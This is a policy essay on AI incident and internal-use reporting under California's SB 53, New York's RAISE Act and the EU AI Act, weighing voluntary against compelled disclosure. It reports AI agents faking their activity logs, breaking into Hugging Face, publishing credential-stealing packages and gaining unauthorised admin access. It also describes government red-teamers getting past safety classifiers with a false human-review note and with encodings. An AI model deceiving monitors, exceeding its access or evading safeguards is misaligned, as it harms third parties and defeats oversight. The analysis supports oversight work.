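SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives one American state, California, a regular view of internal use. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives to the office in writing.

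In the six-month example, a company on the three-month schedule would send a summary by about day 90, roughly two months before federal testers received the model. That improves on an arrangement tied to release. But a company that persuaded the state that a six-month schedule was reasonable might not send anything until the model was on sale.

The summaries may also lack detail. California gets the company's description of its assessment but not the test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for the state to check the description. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that did little assessment would not have much to summarise. The law limits this by requiring each large developer to publish and follow a plan for managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum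 standard for the plan.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has almost the same wording on internal use. The European rules are less clear. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models, and how they protect it. But this information goes in a detailed report due when the company puts the model on the market. Kwon and Casper say that for a model that stays inside the company, the office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety processes. They also suggest that a model might legally count as on the market once a company builds it into a system for its own use in Europe, though nobody has tested that reading yet.

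Almost nothing is public about the summaries California has received. In May 2026 the Cal OES page had a secure portal for submissions but listed no filings. A developer reporting every three months should have sent about three summaries by December. Outsiders can't tell which companies have filed, which have chosen a different schedule, or how long the summaries are.

The legislature chose this secrecy. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to the bill removed assessments of internal models from public disclosure and replaced them with confidential summaries. The statute, as reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, also exempts the summaries from the state's public records law. Kwon and Casper write that Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies and the federal government. It is unclear whether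 this power covers internal-use summaries as well as incident reports. If it doesn't, the federal specialists best able to judge the summaries may never read them.

The public will probably not get even a summary of how companies use models internally. Cal OES must publish an annual report starting in 2027, but a bill analysis from the California Legislature describes the report as covering critical safety incidents and does not mention internal use.

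In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the basic design of California's SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues accept that the state still has to strengthen its evaluation capacity and deal with AI that automates AI research. So far, California trusts what companies say about their internal use of models much more than it verifies it.

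### Trade secrets, security and constant change

Companies have legitimate reasons to say little about their internal models, because competitors would like to know how they train and test them and which experiments worked. This is a good argument against publishing the details, but a much weaker one against reporting them in confidence, especially where the law exempts the reports from public records requests. Many useful facts would reveal little even if they leaked. For example, the date staff started using a model might show a rival how far behind it is without showing it how to catch up.

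Security is a stronger objection, because thieves can steal a confidential report. A description of how a company monitors its staff would help a dishonest employee avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend putting this material in a separate confidential annex for regulators. They also advise companies to consider, when redacting public summaries, that a misbehaving AI system might read them. The agency would need secure storage and expert staff. Kwon and Casper consider this a substantial demand, but one that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines have already met.

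Secrecy also weakens security. Strong protection for an internal model is expensive and slows down the people using it, so a company racing its competitors has reason to skimp on it. If officials can't see how the company guards a model, they can't warn it that the protection is inadequate.

Internal models also change constantly, and confidentiality does not solve that problem. A developer may have many short-lived versions of a model in use, and reporting on each would overwhelm both the company and the regulator. Delaney and colleagues would limit reports to internal systems that are riskier than anything the company has released. A system could qualify because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or came from a new training method that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. If several similar models qualified, the company would report on the riskiest and explain why its argument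 also covered the others.

The company would have 14 days to send an update if a change undermined its earlier argument that the system was safe. A quarterly report would catch small changes that add up. The guide also asks companies to give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out, so that a regulator can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. This approach would make reporting manageable, but the company would still decide for itself whether a change had undermined its argument.

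### A proposal for federal reporting

The October proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation would give the federal government this kind of information by law, including how extensively major developers use their own AI to build new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). The group published it while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta).

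Americans for Responsible Innovation had described a fuller scheme in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). It would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and had trained or begun to train a model using 10²⁶ calculations, a scale that only the largest training runs reach. Every quarter, these companies would file confidential figures on how far AI had automated their research and how people were overseeing it. They would report any material change within four business days. The government would publish the combined results once a year. The rules on safety standards and inspections would treat internal use as deployment.

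Under this scheme, officials could hear about the model in the six-month example within a week of its first use, if it made a material difference to the company's research. Otherwise, they should see its effect in the next quarterly figures, rather than having to wait until day 150. The company would probably make the first judgment about what counted as material, as it does under the European code.

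The blueprint's main safeguard against underreporting is inspection. Government teams would test models and examine safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve permanently supervises the largest banks. Inspectors who regularly visited a company might find a model missing from its filings, which an official who only read the filings could not do. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. Congress had not passed any such requirement by early December 2026.

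## Does willing cooperation bring richer and faster information?

Quarterly filings and inspections would show officials more of what happens inside AI companies, but they work best when officials already know what to look for. A company that wants to help can point out a danger that nobody in government had thought of, and keep explaining it until officials understand. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) makes this argument in detail, with examples from American regulators of cars, chemicals, tobacco and finance.

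### Why a willing source can tell more

Officials often don't know what to ask. In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to establish that tobacco companies were adding nicotine to cigarettes. Its chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and learned nothing useful. David Kessler, who ran the agency, recalled that his staff could not press a company for more because they did not know exactly what they were looking for. Insiders helped far more, and one confirmed that the technology existed to make tobacco without nicotine. But they were current and former employees speaking in confidence, and the industry wanted them to keep quiet. So the tobacco case is better evidence for protecting whistleblowers than for relying on companies.

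Legal powers don't give agencies all the information they lack. Firms that receive a demand for documents rarely hand over more than it asks for, and an agency that gets a partial answer has trouble proving anything is missing. American law requires chemical companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their studies of toxic substances. When the EPA waived penalties for five years, companies produced 11,000 old studies they had not disclosed. Some said the rules had been unclear, which may be true, but the legal duty had still failed to get the EPA those studies.

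Engineers can also give officials details that a form leaves out. A report might state that a model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks. An engineer who ran the test can add that the model failed the rest because it ran out of time, and that an easy change would probably raise the score. Coglianese and colleagues value this kind of conversation because officials can ask follow-up questions and the source can look for more information. When American road-safety staff needed to know how temperature affected motorcycle brakes, one of them telephoned the trade association.

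Agreements can also change faster than rules. A new federal regulation usually requires a published proposal and time for comments. According to NIST, CAISI's 2026 agreements with developers were drafted to be flexible enough for a rapid response to advances in AI. Even sending a questionnaire can be slow, because an agency needs approval from the White House budget office to put identical questions to more than ten companies. That delay matters less for frontier AI, where an agency might want to question only five companies.

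The last part of the argument is that people speak more freely when nobody can use the answer against them. A firm that reveals its industry's secrets may face legal action and retaliation from other firms. A former executive of a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that after his company cooperated with regulators, competitors sometimes tried to hold up its new construction projects. Private conversations reduce this risk by hiding the source, but they would probably hide it less well in an industry with only a few leading developers, who could guess which of them had talked.

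Coglianese and colleagues conclude that regulators should usually try informal contact before using their legal powers. They support this with examples and interviews but did not measure how much regulators learned from each method. They also warn officials not to rely on most of what industry volunteers. Companies readily share facts that help them, so the test of cooperation is whether they also share facts that hurt them.

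### Why a company would break ranks

A company might reveal something damaging to its industry if doing so would hurt its competitors more. Coglianese and colleagues illustrate this with a game between two firms that both know about a hazard. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one tells the regulator, it gets 8 and the silent firm gets 0. If both tell, each gets 6. As long as each firm trusts the other to stay silent, both do best by staying silent, since 10 is more than 8.

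Now suppose that firm B could meet a new regulation more cheaply than firm A, so B would get 11 by telling the regulator alone. If both told, B would get 6 and A would get 4. Whatever A does, B gets more by telling. A foresees this and tells as well, because 4 is better than the 0 it would get from staying silent. The regulator learns about the hazard, and each firm gets less than the 10 it would have got had both kept quiet.

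Something like this happened in the 1970s, when aerosol makers were opposing a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs, which showed the government that a ban was feasible. The company had developed water-based propellants 20 years earlier and used CFCs in only a small fraction of its aerosols, so a ban would cost it much less than its rivals.

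Officials can look for the same differences between AI companies. A developer that already guards its model weights well has less to lose by explaining how a thief could defeat the weaker protections that others use. Its information may be accurate, but officials would still need to ask someone else about its own weaknesses. Officials can also create differences where none exist. If B's payoff for telling alone were 9, it would have no reason to speak up, but a regulator could raise that payoff to 11 with small favours such as early news of the agency's plans.

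### What government testers found in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with CAISI and Britain's AISI on the same day in September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. CAISI had early access so that it could learn how the system was built, and it attacked the system after its release in July. The testers found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites where they had logged in.

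At first CAISI thought other protections in the product made the flaws useless to an attacker. Its testers then combined the flaws with planted instructions that hijack an AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

A standard report from OpenAI could not have included these flaws, because the company did not know about them. If CAISI had written a report halfway through its work, it might have dismissed them as harmless. The government learned how serious the flaws were only because skilled people kept working on the product, with some knowledge of its design.

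AISI's work with OpenAI was broader. From May 2025, AISI's testers tried to get past the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without the usual restrictions, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations for danger. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special versions of its systems to help AISI follow up on what the testers found.

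AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to retrain its monitoring systems, while others revealed mistakes in OpenAI's setup of the product that let dangerous material through unchecked. A system card might have reported how many attacks the safeguards blocked, but AISI could also read the monitors' reasoning and see why an attack had succeeded. This helps officials judge whether the same attack would work on the next model.

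Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Government testers got past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. They also found a way of encoding harmful conversations that worked across many subjects, though it might have appeared as a single failure in a table of test results. Anthropic redesigned the system because blocking that one encoding would have left the underlying weakness in place.

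The testers could see the classifiers' scores for each message, so they knew when an attack was getting closer to working. The two sides were in touch daily during the busiest periods. A law could make a company provide access to its model and supply documents, but it would be much harder to make the company's engineers this helpful.

These are good examples of rich and fast information, although the public version comes mainly from the companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) directed readers to the companies' posts on the day they appeared, and NIST (2025) did the same about two weeks later. Even AISI's judgement that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger appears in OpenAI's post. The companies could have left out findings about problems they had not fixed.

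Cooperation was also easy in these tests because the companies and governments both wanted to stop outsiders from misusing the products, and the governments provided expert help that the companies would otherwise have had to find elsewhere. The posts are not evidence that a company would be equally open about a safety test it had skipped or a warning its managers had ignored.

### The cryptography reports of 2026

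In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the government has adopted to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

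VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private discussions had begun by the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

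A standard form would probably not have produced this information. Nothing had gone wrong, so there was no incident to report. A form could have required scores on known hacking tests, but these discoveries were new mathematics. The most useful part was arguably a forecast of what the models might do with more computing power, which officials could assess only by questioning the researchers. Companies might have mentioned the danger in the quarterly summaries California requires, but those go to a state emergency office that has no codebreakers.

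The government also had time to act. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography and issued guidance for companies. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move by several years, to the first half of 2027. VandeHei reports that the NSA's warning came sooner than even the companies expected.

Outsiders have to take the companies' word that they reported promptly. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) reports that they will not publish their methods either. Withholding these details is sensible while much of the internet still depends on the old systems, but it makes the official messages hard to assess. Three agencies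 including the NSA found no immediate and widespread threat, while on the same day the NSA separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to the Rupture Brief.

The companies also risked little by reporting a weakness that was not their fault and that threatened their own systems. OpenAI was much slower to volunteer information about its own agents' misbehaviour that year, and took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. This suggests that governments can rely on cooperation more to learn what a model can do than to find out what its developer did wrong.

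The administration has since responded to the discoveries by asking the companies to pause this work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. He also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the government sees more than the published record suggests. But a company that expects to be asked to stop may wait longer before reporting its next discovery.

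### Secrecy as a reward

For many years American law encouraged companies to volunteer information by keeping it more private than information they had to provide. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered what "confidential" meant in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992).

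The case was about safety reports from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry founded after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. The institute collected candid comments from plant workers and gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that they stay private. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the commission for copies, and the commission refused.

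Under a test the court adopted in 1974, information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the provider's competitive position. In 1992 it kept this test for information that the law required people to provide. By seven votes to four, it adopted a test that was easier to meet for volunteered information, which would be confidential if the provider did not customarily release that kind of material to the public.

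The court reasoned that people who don't have to help the government may refuse if they fear that their information will become public, which leaves officials less well informed. A company with a legal duty to report has to continue even if its information is published, so publication presumably does not reduce what officials receive. The trial judge knew that the commission could have forced its licensees to hand over the reports, but he preferred voluntary delivery because he thought compulsion was "less conducive to candor, accuracy, and timeliness".

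The Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) explained the two standards to federal agencies. A company that volunteered a list of its safety failures only had to show that it normally kept such lists private to keep the list secret. If a law had required the list, the case for secrecy would usually have depended on competitive harm, and embarrassment alone might not have been enough.

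The Supreme Court removed most of this advantage in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from the food-stamp programme, and a grocery trade group fought the release. The court held that Exemption 4 does not require proof of substantial competitive harm. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary.

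This test does not depend on whether the company volunteered the information, so a company that must report to a federal agency can now get much the same secrecy as one that chooses to, provided the agency promises it. That weakens the legal argument for voluntary disclosure. California also offered secrecy in SB 53, which exempted summaries of internal use from the state's public records law.

Companies that volunteer information keep some advantages. Coglianese and colleagues mention a 2002 law that protects confidential information volunteered about critical infrastructure, such as telecommunications and energy systems. A report that a model could disable a power grid might qualify for this protection, but a report on how a company trains its models probably would not.

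Protection from public release is also weaker than a promise not to use the information against the company. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold a document but does not by itself forbid release, although other laws protect trade secrets. It also does not stop officials from using the document's contents in an investigation. Limits on punishment, like those aviation regulators offer people who report safety mistakes, would be more reassuring to a developer worried about lawsuits or export controls.

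### Threats, friendships and absentees

Companies may cooperate because they fear regulation. When Kessler took an interest in regulating tobacco, the head of Philip Morris let FDA staff tour one of its factories, although the agency had no legal right to inspect it. Nobody on Kessler's team had been inside a cigarette plant before. Coglianese and colleagues think the company was probably trying to prevent or soften regulation. They also suggest that regulators bluff about being ready to impose a costly rule, so that firms will supply the facts needed to improve it.

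If AI companies cooperate for the same reason, a government that rules out legislation may gradually learn less. There is some evidence against this, since OpenAI and Anthropic worked closely with CAISI in the summer of 2025, after Trump had revoked the federal reporting duty. But California was then considering SB 53, which became law in September, so the companies still had a reason to show that voluntary testing worked.

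Officials may also become too friendly with the companies and soften their criticism to keep access, a concern METR acknowledged about its own review of OpenAI. Government testers would also have to consider how Congress would react if a company withdrew. Coglianese and colleagues accept this danger but weigh it against the danger of deciding in ignorance. They think some private dealing is worthwhile if it reduces the total harm from both.

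One proposal is to release records of private conversations after three to five years and have auditors look for abuse in the meantime. For AI, release after that delay would do the companies little harm, because the models would be obsolete. Release would also come too late to correct a bad decision about those models, but officials might be more careful if they knew that others would eventually read what they had said. Auditors with access to the original test results could check much sooner whether an agency had toned down its findings.

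Voluntary cooperation gives governments little information about companies that refuse to take part. After the attacks of September 2001, the EPA asked several dozen chemical plants to let it inspect their security. It had little power to compel them, and only a few cooperated. A plant with poor security had a reason to refuse, as would an AI developer that had skipped its safety tests. Regulations apply to a whole industry, but Coglianese and colleagues warn that the firms most eager to volunteer may be unlike the others.

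### Five companies

Voluntary disclosure may draw more information from the companies that take part, but it can miss a company entirely. Which matters more depends on which companies pose the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five companies knows 100 facts that a government needs. Under voluntary disclosure, four companies share 90 facts each and the fifth shares none. Under compelled reporting, all five share 50 each. The government learns more in total under voluntary disclosure, 360 facts compared with 250, but learns nothing from the fifth company.

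Voluntary disclosure gives the government 360 of the 500 facts (72%), while compelled reporting gives it 250 (50%). If one of the 500 facts reveals a serious danger, and each is equally likely to be that one, officials are more likely to learn of it through voluntary disclosure. But they would not learn of it that way if the danger were at the fifth company.

| Where the danger lies | Chance of learning of it: four share 90%, one shares nothing | Chance of learning of it: all five share 50% |
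|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at any company | 72% | 50% |
| At one of the four cooperative companies | 90% | 50% |
| At the company that shares nothing | 0% | 50% |

Let p be the probability that the fifth company holds the dangerous fact. Officials then have a 0.9 × (1 − p) chance of learning about it through voluntary disclosure. This equals the 50% chance under compelled reporting when p is 4/9, or about 44%. Compelled reporting is therefore better only if the fifth company is more than 3.2 times as likely as each of the others to hold the dangerous fact. That is a large difference, but a company that refuses all cooperation could well be that much riskier.

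Voluntary disclosure works especially well when every company discovers the same danger, because officials need to hear about it only once. The cryptographic weaknesses were roughly this kind of danger, since Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs separately and either report would have alerted the NSA. If the four cooperative companies decide independently, the chance that all of them withhold such a danger is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Under compelled reporting, the chance that all five leave it out is about 3% if they also decide independently. But if they leave it out because the form has no question about it, they will probably all do so, and the chance that officials miss it rises to 50%.

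It also matters which facts the cooperative companies withhold. If each withholds its ten most dangerous, officials learn 72% of all the facts but none of the ones they most need. A legal duty to report just those ten would be more useful than voluntary disclosure of the other 90, provided officials knew enough to ask for them.

A government could also do both, requiring 50 facts from every company and inviting them to volunteer the rest. If the four companies still shared 90 each, the government would have 410 facts, or 82%, including 50 from the fifth company, which had volunteered nothing. The four might share less once a law set a minimum, but the total would fall below the original 360 only if they shared fewer than 77.5 facts each on average.

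## Does compelled reporting invite minimal compliance?

The five-company example assumed that a company under a legal duty would share half of what a government needs to know, but it might share much less. Minimal compliance means meeting the wording of a reporting duty while telling the authority as little as possible. One reason to expect it, according to Coglianese and colleagues, is that firms rarely hand over more than a formal demand covers.

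A report may be thin because the company withheld information the law required, or because the law never required it. The government needs inspectors and bigger fines to fix the first problem, but lawmakers need to change the law to fix the second. There is plenty of evidence from 2026 that the law didn't require the missing information, and only a little, most of it disputed, that companies withheld information it did require.

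### Ways to comply and reveal little

A company can meet a long list of requirements without telling officials anything they want to know. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer releasing a new model to publish seven items that could all appear in a product brochure: the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but the law sets no minimum level of detail.

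Incident reports can be just as thin. Cal OES's reporting system has to collect the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Suppose a model deceives its monitoring system and reaches the internet. The company could report that on 8 July, during internal use, a model deceived its monitoring system and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. It would not have to explain how the model deceived the system, how many other systems it reached or whether staff had missed earlier warnings.

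The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, points out in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* (2026) that companies may choose whether to update a report. SB 53 does not let Cal OES order a technical investigation or a follow-up. The state's Department of Justice has general powers to investigate, but it would first have to suspect that a company's short statement concealed something.

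Lawyers have good reason to keep such statements short. After the attack on Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and a detailed report could help anyone who later sued. When a rule is ambiguous, a careful lawyer will usually favour the reading that requires less. SB 53 makes that choice fairly safe, because its ban on misleading statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption protects honest mistakes, but it also gives companies a defence whenever the wording is unclear.

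A company can also have less to report because it knows less. California's reporting deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to meet it. That gives companies a reason not to look hard for incidents, as Dahm and colleagues predicted. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar argument about SB 53's summaries of internal use, and recommends requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, but there is no evidence that it left the software off to avoid a reporting duty.

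### What California counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

| Kind of incident | What else the law requires | The Hugging Face breach |
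|---|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Much too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
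| A model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | The deception happens outside a test designed to produce it, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

These conditions leave out some very serious events. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category unless somebody got hurt. The definition of a catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but an AI system that attacked another company's computers by itself would meet the definition only if the attack also did enormous damage.

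Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it can reasonably be read as covering the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that METR's investigation found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, so the test was arguably not "designed to elicit" deception.

It is harder to say whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. One expert might think it did, because hundreds of agents had cooperated in an attack while hiding what they were doing, while another might say that a test with reduced safeguards was poor evidence of what would happen elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI thinks developers can't make this judgement with confidence. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and public information doesn't show whether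 the internal model mainly responsible for the breach passed that threshold.

State officials decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI published its full report 16 days after he spoke, and METR's findings also came out later that month. But the office seems to have kept its view, since a spokesperson told Mission Local in September that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

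As the state reads the law, OpenAI did not have to report the breach, so this is an example of a law requiring too little. The 15-day deadline would not have changed when the public heard about the breach, because OpenAI announced its responsibility the day after it identified its agents. A duty to report could still have given the state a formal account and the power to penalize any material falsehood in it.

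### Who made the definition narrow

Some of the gaps in SB 53 result from industry pressure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They limited some incident categories to incidents that caused harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) also reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

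The smaller fine could give a company much less reason to report an incident. Suppose a company expects news of an incident to cost it $20 million in lost business. If it reports the incident, it loses the $20 million. If it hides the incident, it loses nothing unless it gets caught, in which case it loses the $20 million and pays the fine. With a $1 million fine, a company that cared only about money would report the incident only if it thought the chance of getting caught was above 20/21, or about 95%. With a $10 million fine, it would report if it thought the chance was above 20/30, or about 67%.

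Companies that press for a narrow reporting duty and then do no more than it requires share the blame for what officials don't learn. But the industry was divided over SB 53, which Anthropic supported and OpenAI lobbied against. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

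There was also a reasonable case for a high threshold. A small state office that received a report of every software fault could easily overlook the important ones, and in 2025 AI agents that broke into other companies were still mostly hypothetical.

OpenAI changed its position after the attack. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* described OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

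OpenAI's definition would have covered Hugging Face and probably the Australian Medicare portal. It may not have covered the German wiki, which anyone could edit. It would not have covered the model that gained administrator access inside OpenAI in July, because OpenAI was not a third party. The definition is therefore better suited to incidents that victims can discover themselves than to incidents that only the developer can see.

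The Institute for Law & AI proposes a wider list. Developers would have to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, any case of a model getting around its developer's controls, and any theft of unreleased weights, whether or not harm followed. They would also report near misses. These events are fairly easy to recognise, so a company's lawyers would have less room to argue that one need not be reported.

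Some observers were suspicious of OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. Kimura accepted that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had warned California in 2025 about the burden of regulation on young companies. But SB 53 applies only to developers that train models on a scale few start-ups can afford, so this would be a serious problem only if lawmakers lowered the threshold.

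### The Midas Project and OpenAI's own rules

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke this rule by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

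OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's safety report. Based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had concluded that the model lacked this kind of independence.

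The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could prove this, because an earlier, less capable model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, found nothing ambiguous in the framework. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

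OpenAI violated the law unless its reading of the framework was right, in which case the framework promised less than many readers had thought. Either way, the dispute shows a weakness in holding companies to promises they write themselves, because it is harder to catch a company breaking a vague promise. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

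More encouragingly, The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk level. Before SB 53, breaking the framework would have been embarrassing but not, by itself, illegal under California law. But the state has no routine way to settle such disputes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

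### Europe's duty and its voluntary deadlines

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay", but does not set a deadline in days. The specific deadlines come from the EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily and can use to show that they comply with the Act.

Under Measure 9.3 of the code's safety chapter, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, whereas updates in California are optional.

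The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident fits frontier models badly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) explains that legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular use, before they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a purely digital break-in might not count. The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that include serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

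OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It might have argued that the Act did not apply, since the main model involved was an internal one it never intended to release, and the Act largely concerns models on the European market. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, during the incident. Herbosch thinks Sol's involvement was enough to bring the whole incident within the Act. A similar attack by internal models alone might go unreported.

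OpenAI did not file a report on another incident. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv presents this in its headline as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledges in the article that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

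The RubyGems case is probably the best evidence of a company reporting less than a law required, but it is weak evidence, because a lawyer could conclude in good faith that an attempted theft was not yet a serious breach. OpenAI also sent the Commission a report about the German wiki. A company trying to report as little as possible would have had a good argument for leaving that out too, because the agents had not needed to break in.

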